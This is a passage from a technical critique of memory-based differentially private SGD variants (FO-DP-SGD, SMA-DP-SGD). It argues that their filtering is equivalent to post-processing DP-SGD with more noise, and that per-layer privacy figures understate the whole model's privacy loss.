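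The damping gives less weight to old outputs that differ from the trend, which is a running average of past outputs. FO-DP-SGD measures each old output's distance from the trend, relative to the trend's norm. A larger distance increases the output's cⱼ and so reduces its weight. A confidence factor weakens this effect when the trend's norm is small, because the trend is then unreliable. These quantities depend only on the transcript, so the sensitivity bound of βC applies.

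Partohaghighi and Marcia therefore treat each step as a subsampled Gaussian release with noise multiplier σ/β and add up the RDP bounds across steps. For σ = 1.1 and β = 0.9, the noise multiplier is 1.22. After 1,000 steps with a sampling probability of 0.04, ε is about 7.2 at δ = 10⁻⁵ under the original RDP conversion, compared with 8.6 for DP-SGD at σ = 1.1.

### What SMA-DP-SGD adds

In SMA-DP-SGD, Partohaghighi and Marcia give each layer of the network its own clipping norm, noise and memory. The query for one layer is

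$$r_t=\beta s_t+(1-\beta)\,\omega_t\,\Gamma_t\,\Psi_t\,u(h_t).$$

Four rules control the memory:

- **Spectral tempering** sets how fast a layer forgets. The method fits a power law to the largest eigenvalues of WᵀW, where W is the layer's weight matrix. If the fitted exponent lies between 2 and 6, the memory keeps its power-law weights. Otherwise each weight gets an extra factor e^{−λj}, where λ grows with the distance from that interval but stays below 1. With K = 4 and a = 0.7, the three memory weights are 37%, 33% and 30% without tempering, and approach 70%, 23% and 8% at full strength.
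- **The alignment gate** Γ is the cosine of the angle between the memory and the trend of past outputs, or zero if the cosine is negative.
- **The norm scale** Ψ adjusts the memory to the length of the trend, up to a cap on amplification.
- **The warm-up factor** ω rises from 0 towards 1 over the first steps.

Spectral tempering borrows from WeightWatcher, a tool that estimates the quality of trained networks from their weights alone. Partohaghighi and Marcia call the interval from 2 to 6 a tunable heuristic and not a universal measure of layer quality. None of the four rules looks at the current batch, so the same bound holds for each layer with its own C. (The ratio σ/β for one layer does not measure the privacy loss of the whole model, as the next section explains.)

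### The same algorithm with the noise first

Partohaghighi and Marcia say both methods change the private mechanism itself, not just the optimizer that uses its outputs. A reader can check this claim directly against the definitions.

Anyone who has the transcript can compute u(hₜ), subtract its share from the new output, and divide by β:

$$y_t=\frac{o_t-(1-\beta)\,u(h_t)}{\beta}=s_t+\frac{z_t}{\beta}.$$

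The remaining noise is Gaussian with standard deviation (σ/β)C, so yₜ is exactly what DP-SGD would release at the same model with noise multiplier σ/β.

The calculation also works in reverse:

$$o_t=\beta y_t+(1-\beta)\,u(h_t).$$

At the first step, o₀ = βy₀, so either value determines the other. o₀ and the public settings determine the memory for the next step, so y₁ and o₁ also determine each other, and the same reasoning applies to every later step. The lists y₀, y₁, … and o₀, o₁, … therefore contain the same information.

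For example, if β = 0.9 and one coordinate has a clipped sum of 5, a memory of 20 and a noise draw of −2, FO-DP-SGD releases 4.5 + 2 − 2 = 4.5. Subtracting the memory term, 2, leaves 2.5, and dividing by 0.9 gives about 2.78. DP-SGD gives the same number if its noise draw is −2/0.9 ≈ −2.22.

FO-DP-SGD is therefore DP-SGD with more noise, followed by a recursive filter that averages each new noisy sum with the filter's earlier outputs. With the same batches and correspondingly scaled noise, the two procedures produce the same model at every step. They also have the same privacy loss against any attacker, including one who sees only the finished model.

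The derivation holds for any memory that can be computed from the transcript, however complicated the computation. It applies to each layer of SMA-DP-SGD, including the spectral tempering and gate. It would fail for a memory of raw gradients, because an observer could not subtract it.

Filters of this kind already existed. Zhang, Bu and colleagues (2024), in *DOPPLER*, apply a general linear filter after the noise:

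$$m_t=-\sum_{j\ge1}a_j m_{t-j}+\sum_{j\ge0}b_j g_{t-j},$$

where the g are noisy gradients and the m are filtered ones. Setting b₀ = β, the other b to zero and −aⱼ to (1 − β) times the memory weights gives the filter in FO-DP-SGD. One difference is that DOPPLER's coefficients are fixed, while FO-DP-SGD's damping changes with the transcript. DOPPLER also corrects for the missing history at the start of training, whereas FO-DP-SGD begins with a first step shrunk by the factor β.

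*Fractional-Order Differential Privacy*, another proposal from the University of California, Merced, where Partohaghighi and Marcia work, is even closer to FO-DP-SGD. It describes a power-law filter over already released gradients and justifies the filter's privacy by post-processing. The filter averages the original noisy gradients, while FO-DP-SGD averages outputs that already contain memory.

### What the argument about query structure establishes

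Partohaghighi and Marcia conclude that FO-DP-SGD does more than post-process the outputs of ordinary DP-SGD. They argue that if β < 1 and the memory is not zero, the query rₜ contains a term that sₜ lacks, and the fresh noise is added after that term is included.

The premise is correct, and it is why a privacy proof for the algorithm in this form has to bound the sensitivity of rₜ.

The conclusion does not follow, because privacy depends on the output distribution, and two procedures that order their operations differently can have the same output distribution. The derivation gives an explicit post-processing function that turns DP-SGD outputs at multiplier σ/β into those of FO-DP-SGD.

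Even releases with the original noise multiplier σ would be enough. For σ = 1.1 and β = 0.9, adding independent noise with a multiplier of about 0.53 raises the total multiplier to 1.22, and the filter can then run as before. This is still post-processing, but an observer who saw the releases before the extra noise was added would learn more than FO-DP-SGD reveals.

By contrast, the method in *Enhancing DPSGD via Per-Sample Momentum and Low-Pass Filtering* (Xu, Ranbaduge and colleagues, 2025) changes the information obtained from the data. For each example in the batch, it averages the example's gradients at the last k models and clips the average to length C. It then averages the clipped vectors over the batch, adds noise and applies a low-pass filter. In general, no function of a noisy ordinary clipped sum can reproduce this query, because the averaging happens before clipping, separately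 for each example. The two-point query in DiSK, from Zhang and colleagues, also obtains information that the ordinary query does not. FO-DP-SGD, however, only multiplies the ordinary clipped sum by a public number and adds a vector that the observer already knows.

### Old noise in the memory

The memory contains both old gradients and old noise. Partohaghighi and Marcia separate the two algebraically and acknowledge that neither method removes the noise. Damping can give an unreliable output less weight, but it reduces that output's gradient and noise together.

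Each noise draw enters the model directly and then again through the memory. When the memory weights are fixed and sum to one, the total effect of a draw on the model is

$$1+(1-\beta)+(1-\beta)^2+\dots=\frac1\beta$$

times its original size, multiplied by the learning rate over L. A clipped sum first enters with weight β, so its total weight is β × 1/β = 1. Over a long run, then, the model receives each clipped sum at full weight and each noise draw at 1/β times its size, exactly as in unfiltered DP-SGD with multiplier σ/β.

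The table gives noise levels in units of C, with σ = 1.1 and a memory of only the previous output (K = 2). The long-run figure is the standard deviation of the total noise over many steps, divided by the square root of the number of steps.

| β | Noise in one output | Long-run noise per step |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 0.90 | 1.11 | 1.22 |
| 0.65 | 1.17 | 1.69 |
| 0.10 | 2.52 | 11.00 |

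At β = 0.65, filtering lowers the noise in one output from 1.69 to 1.17, but leaves the long-run noise unchanged. The filter makes individual steps less erratic, which can help when the learning rate is so high that single noisy steps harm training. With small steps, the noise already averages out as updates accumulate.

Zhang and colleagues argue that filtering helps because gradients tend to change slowly from step to step, while the privacy noise is equally strong at all frequencies. A low-pass filter keeps slow changes and suppresses fast ones, and it raised test accuracy by 3% to 10% in their experiments. Low-frequency noise still passes through with the gradient.

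This filter can also do worse than plain DP-SGD, as Xu and colleagues found in one setting when training a five-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs. They attribute the worse result to clipping bias. A large true gradient can offset this bias, they argue, but the filter mixes in old gradients that may point in other directions.

Evidence on momentum, a related form of memory, is also mixed. *The Marginal Value of Momentum for Small Learning Rate SGD* (Wang, Malladi and colleagues, 2023) studied training in which gradient noise is the main source of instability. Its theory suggests that SGD behaves much the same with and without momentum when the learning rate is small, and in its experiments momentum brought limited benefits when the best learning rate was not very large. In private training, *Improving Differentially Private SGD via Randomly Sparsified Gradients* (2021)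 warns that momentum carries forward all earlier noise. *Practical and Private (Deep) Learning without Sampling or Shuffling* (2021) reports that on CIFAR-10, momentum helped DP-SGD in short runs, but plain DP-SGD did better in long ones.

### Accuracy with and without memory in FO-DP-SGD

Partohaghighi and Marcia tested FO-DP-SGD on small subsets of the image datasets CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). By default, each experiment used 5,000 training images and 2,000 test images. The model was a fully connected network with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units. The clipping norm was 1, σ was 1.1 and the sampling probability was 0.04, so batches averaged 200 images.

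Over five random seeds, FO-DP-SGD with β = 0.9 reached an average accuracy of 36.5% (95% confidence interval 35.6–37.5%), compared with 32.4% (31.3–33.5%) for β = 1, which is plain DP-SGD. Partohaghighi and Marcia do not say which dataset these figures are for. All seeds used the same training and test images, so the intervals do not cover variation between datasets. On CIFAR-10, 250 epochs took 60.1 seconds with FO-DP-SGD and 59.1 seconds with DP-SGD.

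Both runs had σ = 1.1, so FO-DP-SGD also had the smaller ε after the same number of steps. Its gain of about four percentage points therefore did not come from a larger privacy budget. The gain is surprising given the equivalence, because FO-DP-SGD added more noise to the clipped sum and applied only a light filter.

The high noise level limits what the memory can contribute. With ten output classes, the network has about 199,000 parameters, so the noise vector is about 490 long. The sum of clipped gradients over 200 images is at most 200 long, and usually much shorter because the gradients do not all point the same way. *Spectral Gradient Orthogonalization Improves Differentially Private Training at Scale* (Shanmugam, Barnes and Taylor, 2026) measured this imbalance for a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 4. With batches of 256, the noise was about 17 times as long as the average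 clipped gradient. The gradient was longer than the noise only at a batch size of 4,096.

So much noise also makes inconsistency hard to detect. In high dimensions, independent noise draws have nearly the same length and are almost at right angles to each other. If the outputs are independent noise and the trend gives the newest output a weight of 0.1, the inconsistency scores of the last seven outputs all lie between 4.0 and 4.2, so the damping is close to a fixed exponential decay. Noise also lengthens the trend, which raises the confidence factor even though the trend contains no useful information.

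Two ablations, experiments that change one part of the method, raise further questions:

- **Changing β.** On CIFAR-100, plain DP-SGD finished far below every run with memory, including β = 0.95. At that value the clipped sum has 95% of the weight and its noise multiplier rises only from 1.10 to 1.16. FO-DP-SGD approaches DP-SGD as β approaches 1, so such a large jump calls for a check that nothing else differed.
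- **Changing the memory weights.** FO-DP-SGD did substantially better than versions with equal or exponentially decaying weights. At β = 0.9, the memory's total share of the query is only 10%. Switching from undamped power-law weights to equal ones moves about 4% of that share, or 0.4% of the query's total weight. Damping can move more, but it still only redistributes the same 10%.

A small change in the filter could matter if training is close to instability, and the learning rate of 0.8 may be high enough to bring it there. Differences in tuning could also explain the results. Partohaghighi and Marcia chose the baselines' settings by validation performance, but they give no learning rate for the runs without memory.

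### Memory before or after the noise

The experiment meant to show the advantage of mixing before the noise compared FO-DP-SGD with a method called Post-FM-DP-SGD. Post-FM-DP-SGD first releases ordinary noisy gradients and then combines the newest with a weighted average of earlier ones:

$$v_t=\beta\tilde g_t+(1-\beta)\sum_{j\ge1}w_j\,\tilde g_{t-j}.$$

On CIFAR-10, the filter applied after the noise did better than DP-SGD, and FO-DP-SGD did better still over most of the training run. This ranking held at equal numbers of epochs and over most of the tested range of ε. Partohaghighi and Marcia conclude that it matters where memory enters.

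But the methods differ in their noise multipliers as well as in where they add the noise. Post-FM-DP-SGD uses a multiplier of 1.1 for the clipped sum, while the equivalent multiplier in FO-DP-SGD is 1.22. The two runs therefore have different privacy losses after the same number of epochs, and FO-DP-SGD can take more steps at the same ε.

The filters also differ slightly. Post-FM-DP-SGD averages original noisy gradients, with a total weight of 10% on the remembered ones. FO-DP-SGD averages its own earlier outputs, each of which is 90% that step's noisy sum and 10% older memory. With the same memory weights, the same remembered steps therefore get a total weight of 9%, and older steps get the other 1%. The learning rates may also differ, because the methods have separate learning-rate parameters and only FO-DP-SGD's value is given.

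An exact comparison would run DP-SGD at multiplier σ/β and apply the same recursive filter afterwards. The derivation shows that, with matching random draws, the models must agree up to rounding error. The comparison would therefore be a useful test of the code, but it cannot show a benefit from adding the noise later.

Measuring the benefit of memory itself requires a run with the same noise and no filter. The table shows which quantities the existing comparisons hold equal. The long-run learning rate is η times the total weight that each clipped sum eventually receives.

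| Run | Noise multiplier for the clipped sum | Memory | Long-run learning rate |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| DP-SGD (β = 1) | 1.10 | None | Not given |
| Post-FM-DP-SGD | 1.10 | Plain filter | Not given |
| FO-DP-SGD, K = 8 | 1.22 | Recursive filter | 0.80 |
| FO-DP-SGD, K = 1 | 1.22 | None | 0.72 |
| Missing control: DP-SGD | 1.22 | None | 0.80 |

The run with K = 1 comes closest to the missing control. Its query is βsₜ, so it has no memory but the same privacy loss as the run with K = 8. On CIFAR-10, it did substantially worse than the runs with K = 2, 8 and 32, which is the best evidence that memory helps in this setting. However, the comparison is a plot of training curves without error bars, and the long-run learning rate is 10% lower for K = 1. Raising η from 0.80 to about 0.89 in that run would make the long-run learning rates equal.

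A fair test would use that control, the same number of steps and several seeds, and would tune the learning rate separately for each method. Optimizer settings can reverse such comparisons. When *MOMENT-DP* (2026) compared ways to generate privacy noise, changing only the momentum changed which one worked best.

### Accuracy and runtime of SMA-DP-SGD

SMA-DP-SGD showed a smaller gain. Partohaghighi and Marcia ran each optimizer three times on CIFAR-10, using β = 0.95, a = 0.7 and K = 4 for SMA-DP-SGD. The table gives the average accuracy and standard deviation for these runs and for FO-DP-SGD. DP-SAM is a private method designed to find weights where small changes barely affect the loss.

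| Optimizer | FO-DP-SGD experiment | SMA-DP-SGD experiment |
|---|---:|---:|
| Method with memory | 36.5% ± 0.8 | 34.63% ± 0.03 |
| DP-SGD | 32.4% ± 0.9 | 33.8% ± 0.3 |
| DP-SAM | 32.9% ± 1.1 | 32.2% ± 1.1 |
| DP-Adam | 24.4% ± 1.1 | 33.0% ± 1.0 |

SMA-DP-SGD beat DP-SGD by about 0.8 percentage points, but each method had only three runs and their 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly (34.56–34.71% and 33.06–34.58%). SMA-DP-SGD also had the highest final accuracy on CIFAR-100, and was close to the best methods on MNIST, an easier dataset. DP-Adam was eight points behind DP-SGD in the FO-DP-SGD experiment but less than one point behind in this one. The two experiments are not directly comparable, but the difference suggests that the baselines' results depend heavily on the setup or tuning.

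The memory contributed little to the SMA-DP-SGD updates. Partohaghighi and Marcia report average memory-branch ratios between 0.3% and 1.4%, depending on the spectral interval, with 1.3% for the default interval from 2 to 6. The default interval gave an average memory depth of 3.2 steps, so these measurements must have used a longer memory than the accuracy runs, where K = 4 limits the depth to three steps.

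The alignment gate may not separate useful memory from noise. It compares the memory with a trend made from many of the same noisy outputs, so the two tend to align even if neither contains a useful gradient. Suppose the memory averages the last three outputs equally and the trend gives the newest output a weight of 0.1. The gate then has a value of about 0.68 even if the outputs are pure noise.

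Shuffling the fitted exponents among the layers, with everything else unchanged, would test whether the spectra help. Partohaghighi and Marcia list this test among their ablations but report no result for it. They also do not compare the method with memoryless DP-SGD at the higher noise multiplier, so the 0.8-point gain cannot be attributed to the spectral rule, or even to memory in general.

SMA-DP-SGD took 272.5 seconds in the runtime test, 2.94 times as long as DP-SGD. That test used β = 0.55, a = 0.9 and K = 8, so the published accuracy and runtime come from different configurations. Shortening the memory to K = 4 may not save much time, since FO-DP-SGD's memory added only about 2% to the runtime at K = 8. Most of the extra time probably goes into fitting the eigenvalue distributions, which SMA-DP-SGD does for each layer at every step after the first.

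## Why per-layer figures understate the loss of the whole model

SMA-DP-SGD clips each layer's gradient separately and adds separate noise to each layer. Dividing one layer's noise by its sensitivity gives the per-layer ratio σ/β, which describes only that layer's release at one step. But training releases all the layers together, and a single record can affect all of them, so an attacker can combine weak signals from many layers into a strong one.

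### From one layer to the whole model

Suppose the network has G layers, and layer g has clipping norm C_g and noise multiplier σ_g. With the transcript and the batch draw fixed, as in the proof for a single query, adding Alice's record changes the query in layer g by a vector δ_g of length at most βC_g. The noise in that layer has standard deviation σ_gC_g.

1. Divide each layer's release by σ_gC_g. These numbers are public, so an observer can undo the division and learns exactly as much as before. The noise now has standard deviation 1 everywhere, and Alice's change in layer g has length at most β/σ_g.
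2. Join the layers into one long vector. Each layer has its own coordinates, so the squared lengths add up:

$$\sum_{g=1}^{G}\frac{\|\delta_g\|^2}{\sigma_g^2C_g^2}\;\le\;\beta^2\sum_{g=1}^{G}\frac{1}{\sigma_g^2}.$$

3. Take the square root to get the sensitivity of the rescaled vector. Since its noise has standard deviation 1, the ratio of noise to sensitivity is at least

$$\text{joint ratio}=\frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{\sum_g\sigma_g^{-2}}}\,,\qquad\text{or}\qquad\frac{\sigma}{\beta\sqrt G}\quad\text{if all the multipliers equal }\sigma .$$

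Partohaghighi and Marcia prove this bound for SMA-DP-SGD. With β = 1, it is a rule that McMahan and colleagues published in 2018 for any collection of clipped sums from the same batch. The collection can include more than gradients, so if a developer also releases a noisy training accuracy or noisy batch-normalization statistics, each adds a term to the sum.

With σ = 1.1, β = 0.9 and 16 layers, the per-layer ratio is 1.22 and the joint ratio is 0.31. The gap widens as layers are added. A standard ResNet-18, the network in one of the SMA-DP-SGD experiments, has 21 convolutional and linear layers, so its joint ratio is 0.27.

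In the earlier example of 1,000 training steps, replacing the noise multiplier of 1.22 with the joint ratio of 0.31 raises ε from about 7.2 to a worst case above 100.

The same effect is easier to interpret as an attacker's advantage, which is the share of members the attacker correctly identifies minus the share of non-members it mistakes for members, at the best threshold. For a μ-GDP release, the advantage is at most 2Φ(μ/2) − 1. If each of 16 layers has μ = 0.5, this bound is 0.20 for one layer alone. All 16 together have μ = 0.5 × √16 = 2, which raises the bound to 0.68.

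When the noise multipliers differ, the least noisy layers largely determine the joint ratio. For example, with 15 layers at σ = 10, one at σ = 1, and β = 1, the average multiplier is 9.4, but the joint ratio is 0.93, slightly worse than that of the least noisy layer alone.

### Why subsampled layer costs do not simply add up

The layers share a batch, so one cannot compute a subsampled privacy loss for each layer and add up the losses, as one can for successive training steps. If Alice's record is in the batch, it can affect all 16 layers, and if it is not, it directly affects none of them. The release for one layer therefore gives an attacker evidence about whether her record was used for the others.

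The error can be large. At order α = 2, the RDP cost of a Gaussian release with noise-to-sensitivity ratio s and sampling probability q is

$$\log\!\big(1+q^2(e^{1/s^2}-1)\big).$$

For s = 1.22 and q = 0.04, the formula gives a loss of about 0.0015 per layer, which sums to 0.024 over 16 layers. Applying the formula to the joint ratio for all 16 layers gives 4.3, about 180 times as much.

The right order is therefore to combine the layers into one Gaussian query, apply the subsampling bound once, and then add up the privacy loss across training steps. McMahan and colleagues' software follows this order. A ledger records each randomly drawn batch and every noisy sum computed from it, along with each sum's clipping norm and noise. The accounting program later merges all the sums from one batch into one equivalent query. Because the ledger is separate from the training code, a mistake in choosing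 the clipping norms cannot corrupt the privacy calculation.

### What the SMA-DP-SGD privacy curves plot

Partohaghighi and Marcia plot accumulated privacy loss against training epochs for several values of β. The loss is highest for β = 1 and falls as β decreases. Partohaghighi and Marcia warn that these curves, which use the per-layer ratio σ/β, are diagnostics for an individual layer and should not be read as guarantees for the full model. Their formal guarantee uses the joint ratio at every step.

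A second plot shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 against "accumulated privacy budget" for β = 1, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. The runs with β = 0.7 and 0.5 reach accuracy comparable to or higher than the β = 1 run at a smaller budget. The caption does not specify whether this is the joint budget, and the accompanying text calls the comparison a diagnostic. The horizontal axis probably also shows the per-layer figure, because the summary of the experimental settings states that privacy-cost curves use σ/β.

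If the plotted ε values are per-layer, the order of the curves is still informative. All four runs presumably have the same layers, so joint accounting divides every noise ratio by the same √G, and a smaller β still gives a smaller ε at the same epoch. However, the plotted values cannot be used as privacy guarantees, and the distances between the curves would also change, because ε is not proportional to the noise ratio. Partohaghighi and Marcia do not state σ, so a reader cannot redo the calculation.

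With 16 layers clipped separately at C, mixing in old outputs would have to lower β to 0.25 to bring the joint ratio back up to σ. The accuracy comparison used β = 0.95, which improves the ratio by only about 5%.

### Why the history of one layer is not enough

The joint proof holds the earlier releases of all layers fixed, since each layer's gradient depends on the weights in the others. Even a developer who cares about only one layer cannot fix that layer's history alone and add up its privacy losses over the run.

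The problem appears in a model that predicts a·b·x, where the weights a and b are treated as two layers and the model is fit by least squares with a clipping norm of 1. Suppose a = 0 and the batch contains 1,000 records, each with xy = 1,000. The gradient for a is −1,000b for every record. If b = 0.01, each gradient is −10 and clipping shortens it to −1, so the clipped sum is −1,000. Changing b to −0.01 changes the clipped sum to +1,000.

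Alice's record may have changed b from one of these values to the other at an earlier step. The query for a then changes by 2,000, even if her record is not in the current batch. Fixing the releases for both layers rules this out because b is then the same with and without her record, but b can still differ if only the releases for a are fixed.

An observer who sees only the releases for a can therefore learn something about b. In the example, the observer can infer b's sign almost perfectly from the next noisy sum, and so learn part of how Alice's record affected the other layer. The sum of the per-layer privacy losses therefore doesn't bound even what one layer's releases reveal over several steps. The joint guarantee does cover this observer, because ignoring the other layers' releases is post-processing.

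Per-layer figures do not understate the loss if a developer freezes all the layers but one at public values, as in fine-tuning only the last layer. In that case, G = 1 and the per-layer ratio is the joint ratio.

### When the joint bound is loose

The joint bound is exact only if some record reaches the clipping limit in every layer at the same step. Partohaghighi and Marcia acknowledge their bound may be conservative for this reason. If Alice's gradient reached the limit in four of the 16 layers and was zero in the rest, her total change would be half the bound, and the joint ratio for her record would be 0.61 instead of 0.31.

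Records come close to the bound more often when the clipping norms are small, as is common in private training. Clipping may then shorten most gradients in most layers, which would make the bound nearly tight.

A similar gap appears in networks designed to limit gradient size without clipping. *DP-SGD Without Clipping* (2023) combines the layer limits Δ_g into √(ΣΔ_g²) and notes that this tends to overestimate the true sensitivity, especially in deep networks. The record that produces the largest gradient in one layer may not produce the largest in the others.

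Differential privacy has to cover every possible record, including one that reaches the clipping limit in every layer, so the sensitivity is no lower when typical records stay well below the bound. A developer who wants to use the smaller value has to enforce it, for instance by clipping each layer at C and then clipping the whole gradient at 2C. With 16 layers, this guarantees the joint ratio of 0.61 for every record. The second clipping step shrinks the gradients of records that would have exceeded 2C, but if such records are rare, training should hardly change.

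A small change in the whole can also cause large changes in most of its parts. *Progressive-Resolution Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Azimi-Abarghouyi, 2026) studies a system that splits model updates into coarse and fine digits and releases the digits separately. These are layers of precision, not of a network, but their privacy losses also add up. Going from 0999 to 1000 changes the number by only 1 but changes all four digits. The sensitivity of each part therefore needs its own bound.

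### One clipping norm for the whole gradient

The simplest way to avoid the factor √G is to clip the whole gradient at C, as DP-SGD and DP-Muon do. A record's clipped gradient can then lie entirely in one layer or be spread over several, but its squared lengths across the layers add up to at most C². With noise of σC in every coordinate, the joint ratio is σ/β for any number of layers, which is also the bound for one layer considered alone.

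The next table compares three ways to reach a joint ratio of 1.22 with 16 layers and β = 0.9.

| Clipping rule | Limit in one layer | Limit for the whole gradient | Noise per coordinate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One global norm | C | C | 1.1C |
| Each layer at C | C | 4C | 4.4C |
| Each layer at C/4 | C/4 | C | 1.1C |

The third rule needs no more noise than global clipping, but it removes more of the gradient. If a record's gradient lies entirely in one layer, the rule limits its norm to C/4, compared with C under global clipping.

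Clipping each layer separately still has advantages. A program can clip a layer as soon as it has computed that layer's gradients, without waiting for the length of the whole gradient. It can also treat layers differently in a way that global clipping cannot. However, *On the accuracy and efficiency of group-wise clipping in differentially private optimization* (2023) proves that no choice of layer limits reproduces global clipping in general.

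Two records are enough to show that separate limits for each layer cannot always reproduce clipping to a global norm. Suppose one record's gradient has length 0.3 in the first layer and 2 in the second, while another record's gradient has lengths 0.6 and 0.5. Clipping to a global norm of 1 shortens the first record's gradient in both layers and leaves the second record's gradient unchanged. A separate limit for the first layer would have to be below 0.3 to shorten the first record's gradient there, but it would then also shorten the second record's gradient.

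An algorithm can combine the two approaches by rescaling the layers before clipping them together. McMahan and colleagues give an example with two vectors, one of length at most 1 and the other of length at most 100, where for each record one of the two is zero. Suppose the first can tolerate noise of 0.01 and the second noise of 1. If the algorithm clips them separately, each has a sensitivity of 100 times its noise, and the joint figure is √2 times that, or about 141. If it instead divides the second vector by 100, clips the pair to a total length of 1, adds noise of 0.01 and then scales the second vector back up, the joint figure is only 100, and clipping doesn't shorten any record's vectors.

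*Batch Clipping and Adaptive Layerwise Clipping for Differential Private Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) uses the same idea for networks, multiplying small layer gradients by a large factor before one global clip so that the noise does not overwhelm them. It also considers dividing layers into about four groups by gradient length and clipping each group as a unit. With four groups, the penalty is √4 = 2 instead of √G. The paper's other option is to use each record for only one layer's gradient. This avoids the joint release, but training becomes G separate learning tasks, each needing as much training as the original.

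### Dividing the noise among the layers

If a developer does clip the layers separately, the joint rule leaves a choice about where to put the noise. Let s_g be the sensitivity of layer g and n_g the standard deviation of its noise, and let σ* be the joint ratio the developer wants. Any choice that satisfies

$$\sum_g\frac{s_g^2}{n_g^2}\le\frac{1}{\sigma_*^2}$$

has the same privacy bound. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Layer-wise Gaussian Noise Injection*, read each term of this sum as the layer's share of the privacy budget and compare several ways of dividing it.

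For example, suppose a small layer has 10,000 parameters and a large one has a million, each is clipped at C/√2, and the joint ratio is 1. The noise per coordinate, in units of C, is then as follows.

| Budget shares | Small layer | Large layer | Typical length of the whole noise vector |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Equal | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1,005 |
| Proportional to the number of parameters | 7.11 | 0.71 | 1,005 |
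| Proportional to its square root | 2.35 | 0.74 | 778 |

The large layer has a hundred times as many coordinates as the small one, so slightly less noise in each of them greatly reduces the total. The second rule reduces the large layer's noise too much and adds so much to the small layer that it drowns out the signal there. Tan and colleagues prefer the third rule, which minimizes the total noise when the clipping limits are equal.

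Their experiments are less favourable to per-layer clipping than their summary suggests. The table gives test accuracy at ε = 3, in percent.

| Method | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One global clipping norm | 98.24 | 86.41 | 59.30 |
| Equal layer limits, equal shares | 98.16 | 85.53 | 57.44 |
| Equal layer limits, square-root shares | 98.34 | 86.23 | 58.35 |
| Limits from median gradient lengths, square-root shares | 98.49 | 86.81 | 58.19 |

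Tan and colleagues report that their method beats global clipping on MNIST and FashionMNIST, but on FashionMNIST only with clipping limits taken from the median gradient lengths in the private data. They concede that choosing limits this way has no formal privacy guarantee, because it reads the data without adding noise. With equal limits, which do have a guarantee, global clipping does better on two of the three datasets. Several of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

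Private estimates of the gradient lengths can close this gap. *Exploring the Limits of Differentially Private Deep Learning with Group-wise Clipping* (2022) found that fixed layer limits reduce accuracy, but limits that adapt during training can match the accuracy of global clipping. At each step, the algorithm counts the gradients it clipped in each layer, adds noise to the counts, and uses the noisy counts to adjust the limits.

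The counts are extra queries on the same batch, so the joint rule gives their price. If each record adds either +½ or −½ to each of K counts, and the noise on a count has standard deviation σ_b, the counts use a fraction

$$r=\frac{K/(4\sigma_b^2)}{1/\sigma^2}=\frac{K\sigma^2}{4\sigma_b^2}$$

of the RDP budget. For 16 layers and σ = 1, noise of σ_b = 20 on each count costs 1% of the budget. Such noise is tolerable when a batch contains thousands of records.

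A cruder way to account for layers is to split ε among them by basic composition. *An Adaptive Gradient Clipping and Noise Injection Mechanism* (2026) divides the total ε evenly among the training rounds and then among the layers, and adds Laplace noise to each layer. A layer that gets 1/16 of a round's ε needs 16 times the noise it would need with the round's full ε. With Gaussian noise and the joint rule, the factor is only 4.

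### Layer weights whose squares sum to one

More generally, a developer can give layer g a fixed weight w_g and limit its gradient to w_gC. If the squares of the weights sum to one, a record's total length is at most

$$\sqrt{\sum_g w_g^2C^2}=C ,$$

and noise of σC in every layer gives a joint ratio of σ, with no factor of √G. Equal weights of 1/√G are the special case in which every layer has the same limit. A smaller weight protects a layer more strongly, since the noise there stays the same while each record's contribution shrinks.

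*Mitigating Membership Inference in Intermediate Representations with Differentially Private Training* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses such weights to protect the layers that leak most. Its method, LM-DP-SGD, first trains a similar model on public data and attacks each of that model's layers. Layers that were easy to attack get smaller weights w_g. During private training, the method sets the length of each record's gradient in layer g to w_g times the record's globally clipped length.

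The squares of the weights sum to one, but LM-DP-SGD recomputes the weights at every step from the unclipped gradients in the private batch. Adding Alice's record therefore changes the weights, and the new weights apply to everybody else's gradient too. Meng and colleagues argue that this causes no privacy loss because the weights come only from the gradients and the public attack results, but the gradients are private data.

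Suppose 1,000 records each have a gradient of length 0.6C in the first of two layers and 0.8C in the second, all pointing the same way, and the attacks succeeded equally often on both layers. The weights are then 0.6 and 0.8, and the sums in the two layers have lengths of 600C and 800C. Now add Alice's record, whose gradient points the same way but has length 1,000,000C, all in the first layer. The formula for the weights uses the length before clipping, so her record changes the weights to about 1 and 0.0008, and the sums become about 1,001C and 0.8C. Adding her record moves the result by about 894C, but the privacy proof allows for a change of at most C.

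Computing the weights from the public model or from earlier noisy releases solves this problem. The transcript then determines the weights, so for a fixed transcript the sensitivity is C, as claimed.

### Low leakage in one layer

Meng and colleagues measured leakage through the outputs of individual layers, which some services give customers instead of a final answer. For each layer, they trained an attack to tell whether an image had been in the training data. The table shows the attack's accuracy, in percent, for five convolutional layers of an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. Both private methods had a nominal ε of 8.

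| Training method | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 5 | Layer 7 | Layer 8 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No privacy | 59.6 | 64.9 | 68.3 | 71.6 | 73.1 |
| DP-SGD | 57.0 | 63.2 | 65.5 | 67.3 | 69.8 |
| LM-DP-SGD | 59.0 | 64.3 | 65.2 | 66.5 | 67.9 |

Deeper layers leaked more. LM-DP-SGD lowered the highest leakage figure by about two percentage points and raised the first layer's figure by the same amount. This redistributed the protection, as intended, but the method's actual ε is unknown as long as the weights depend on unprotected gradients.

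An attacker who sees the outputs of several layers can combine them and may do better than the best single-layer attack, so the leakage of the most vulnerable layer is not an upper limit for the whole model. Meng and colleagues argue that this layer dominates the overall leakage, and that reducing its leakage therefore limits what an attacker can achieve, but their argument holds for an attacker who sees only one layer's output. Because the outputs of neighbouring layers are closely related, the advantage from combining them would probably grow more slowly than in the example with 16 independent releases.

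The 57.0% for the first layer does not show that its weights need little noise. It is the average success rate of one kind of attack, and a stronger attack, or an attack on an unusual record, could succeed more often. The attack also examines the layer's output in the finished model, whereas the privacy guarantee has to cover every noisy gradient released during training.

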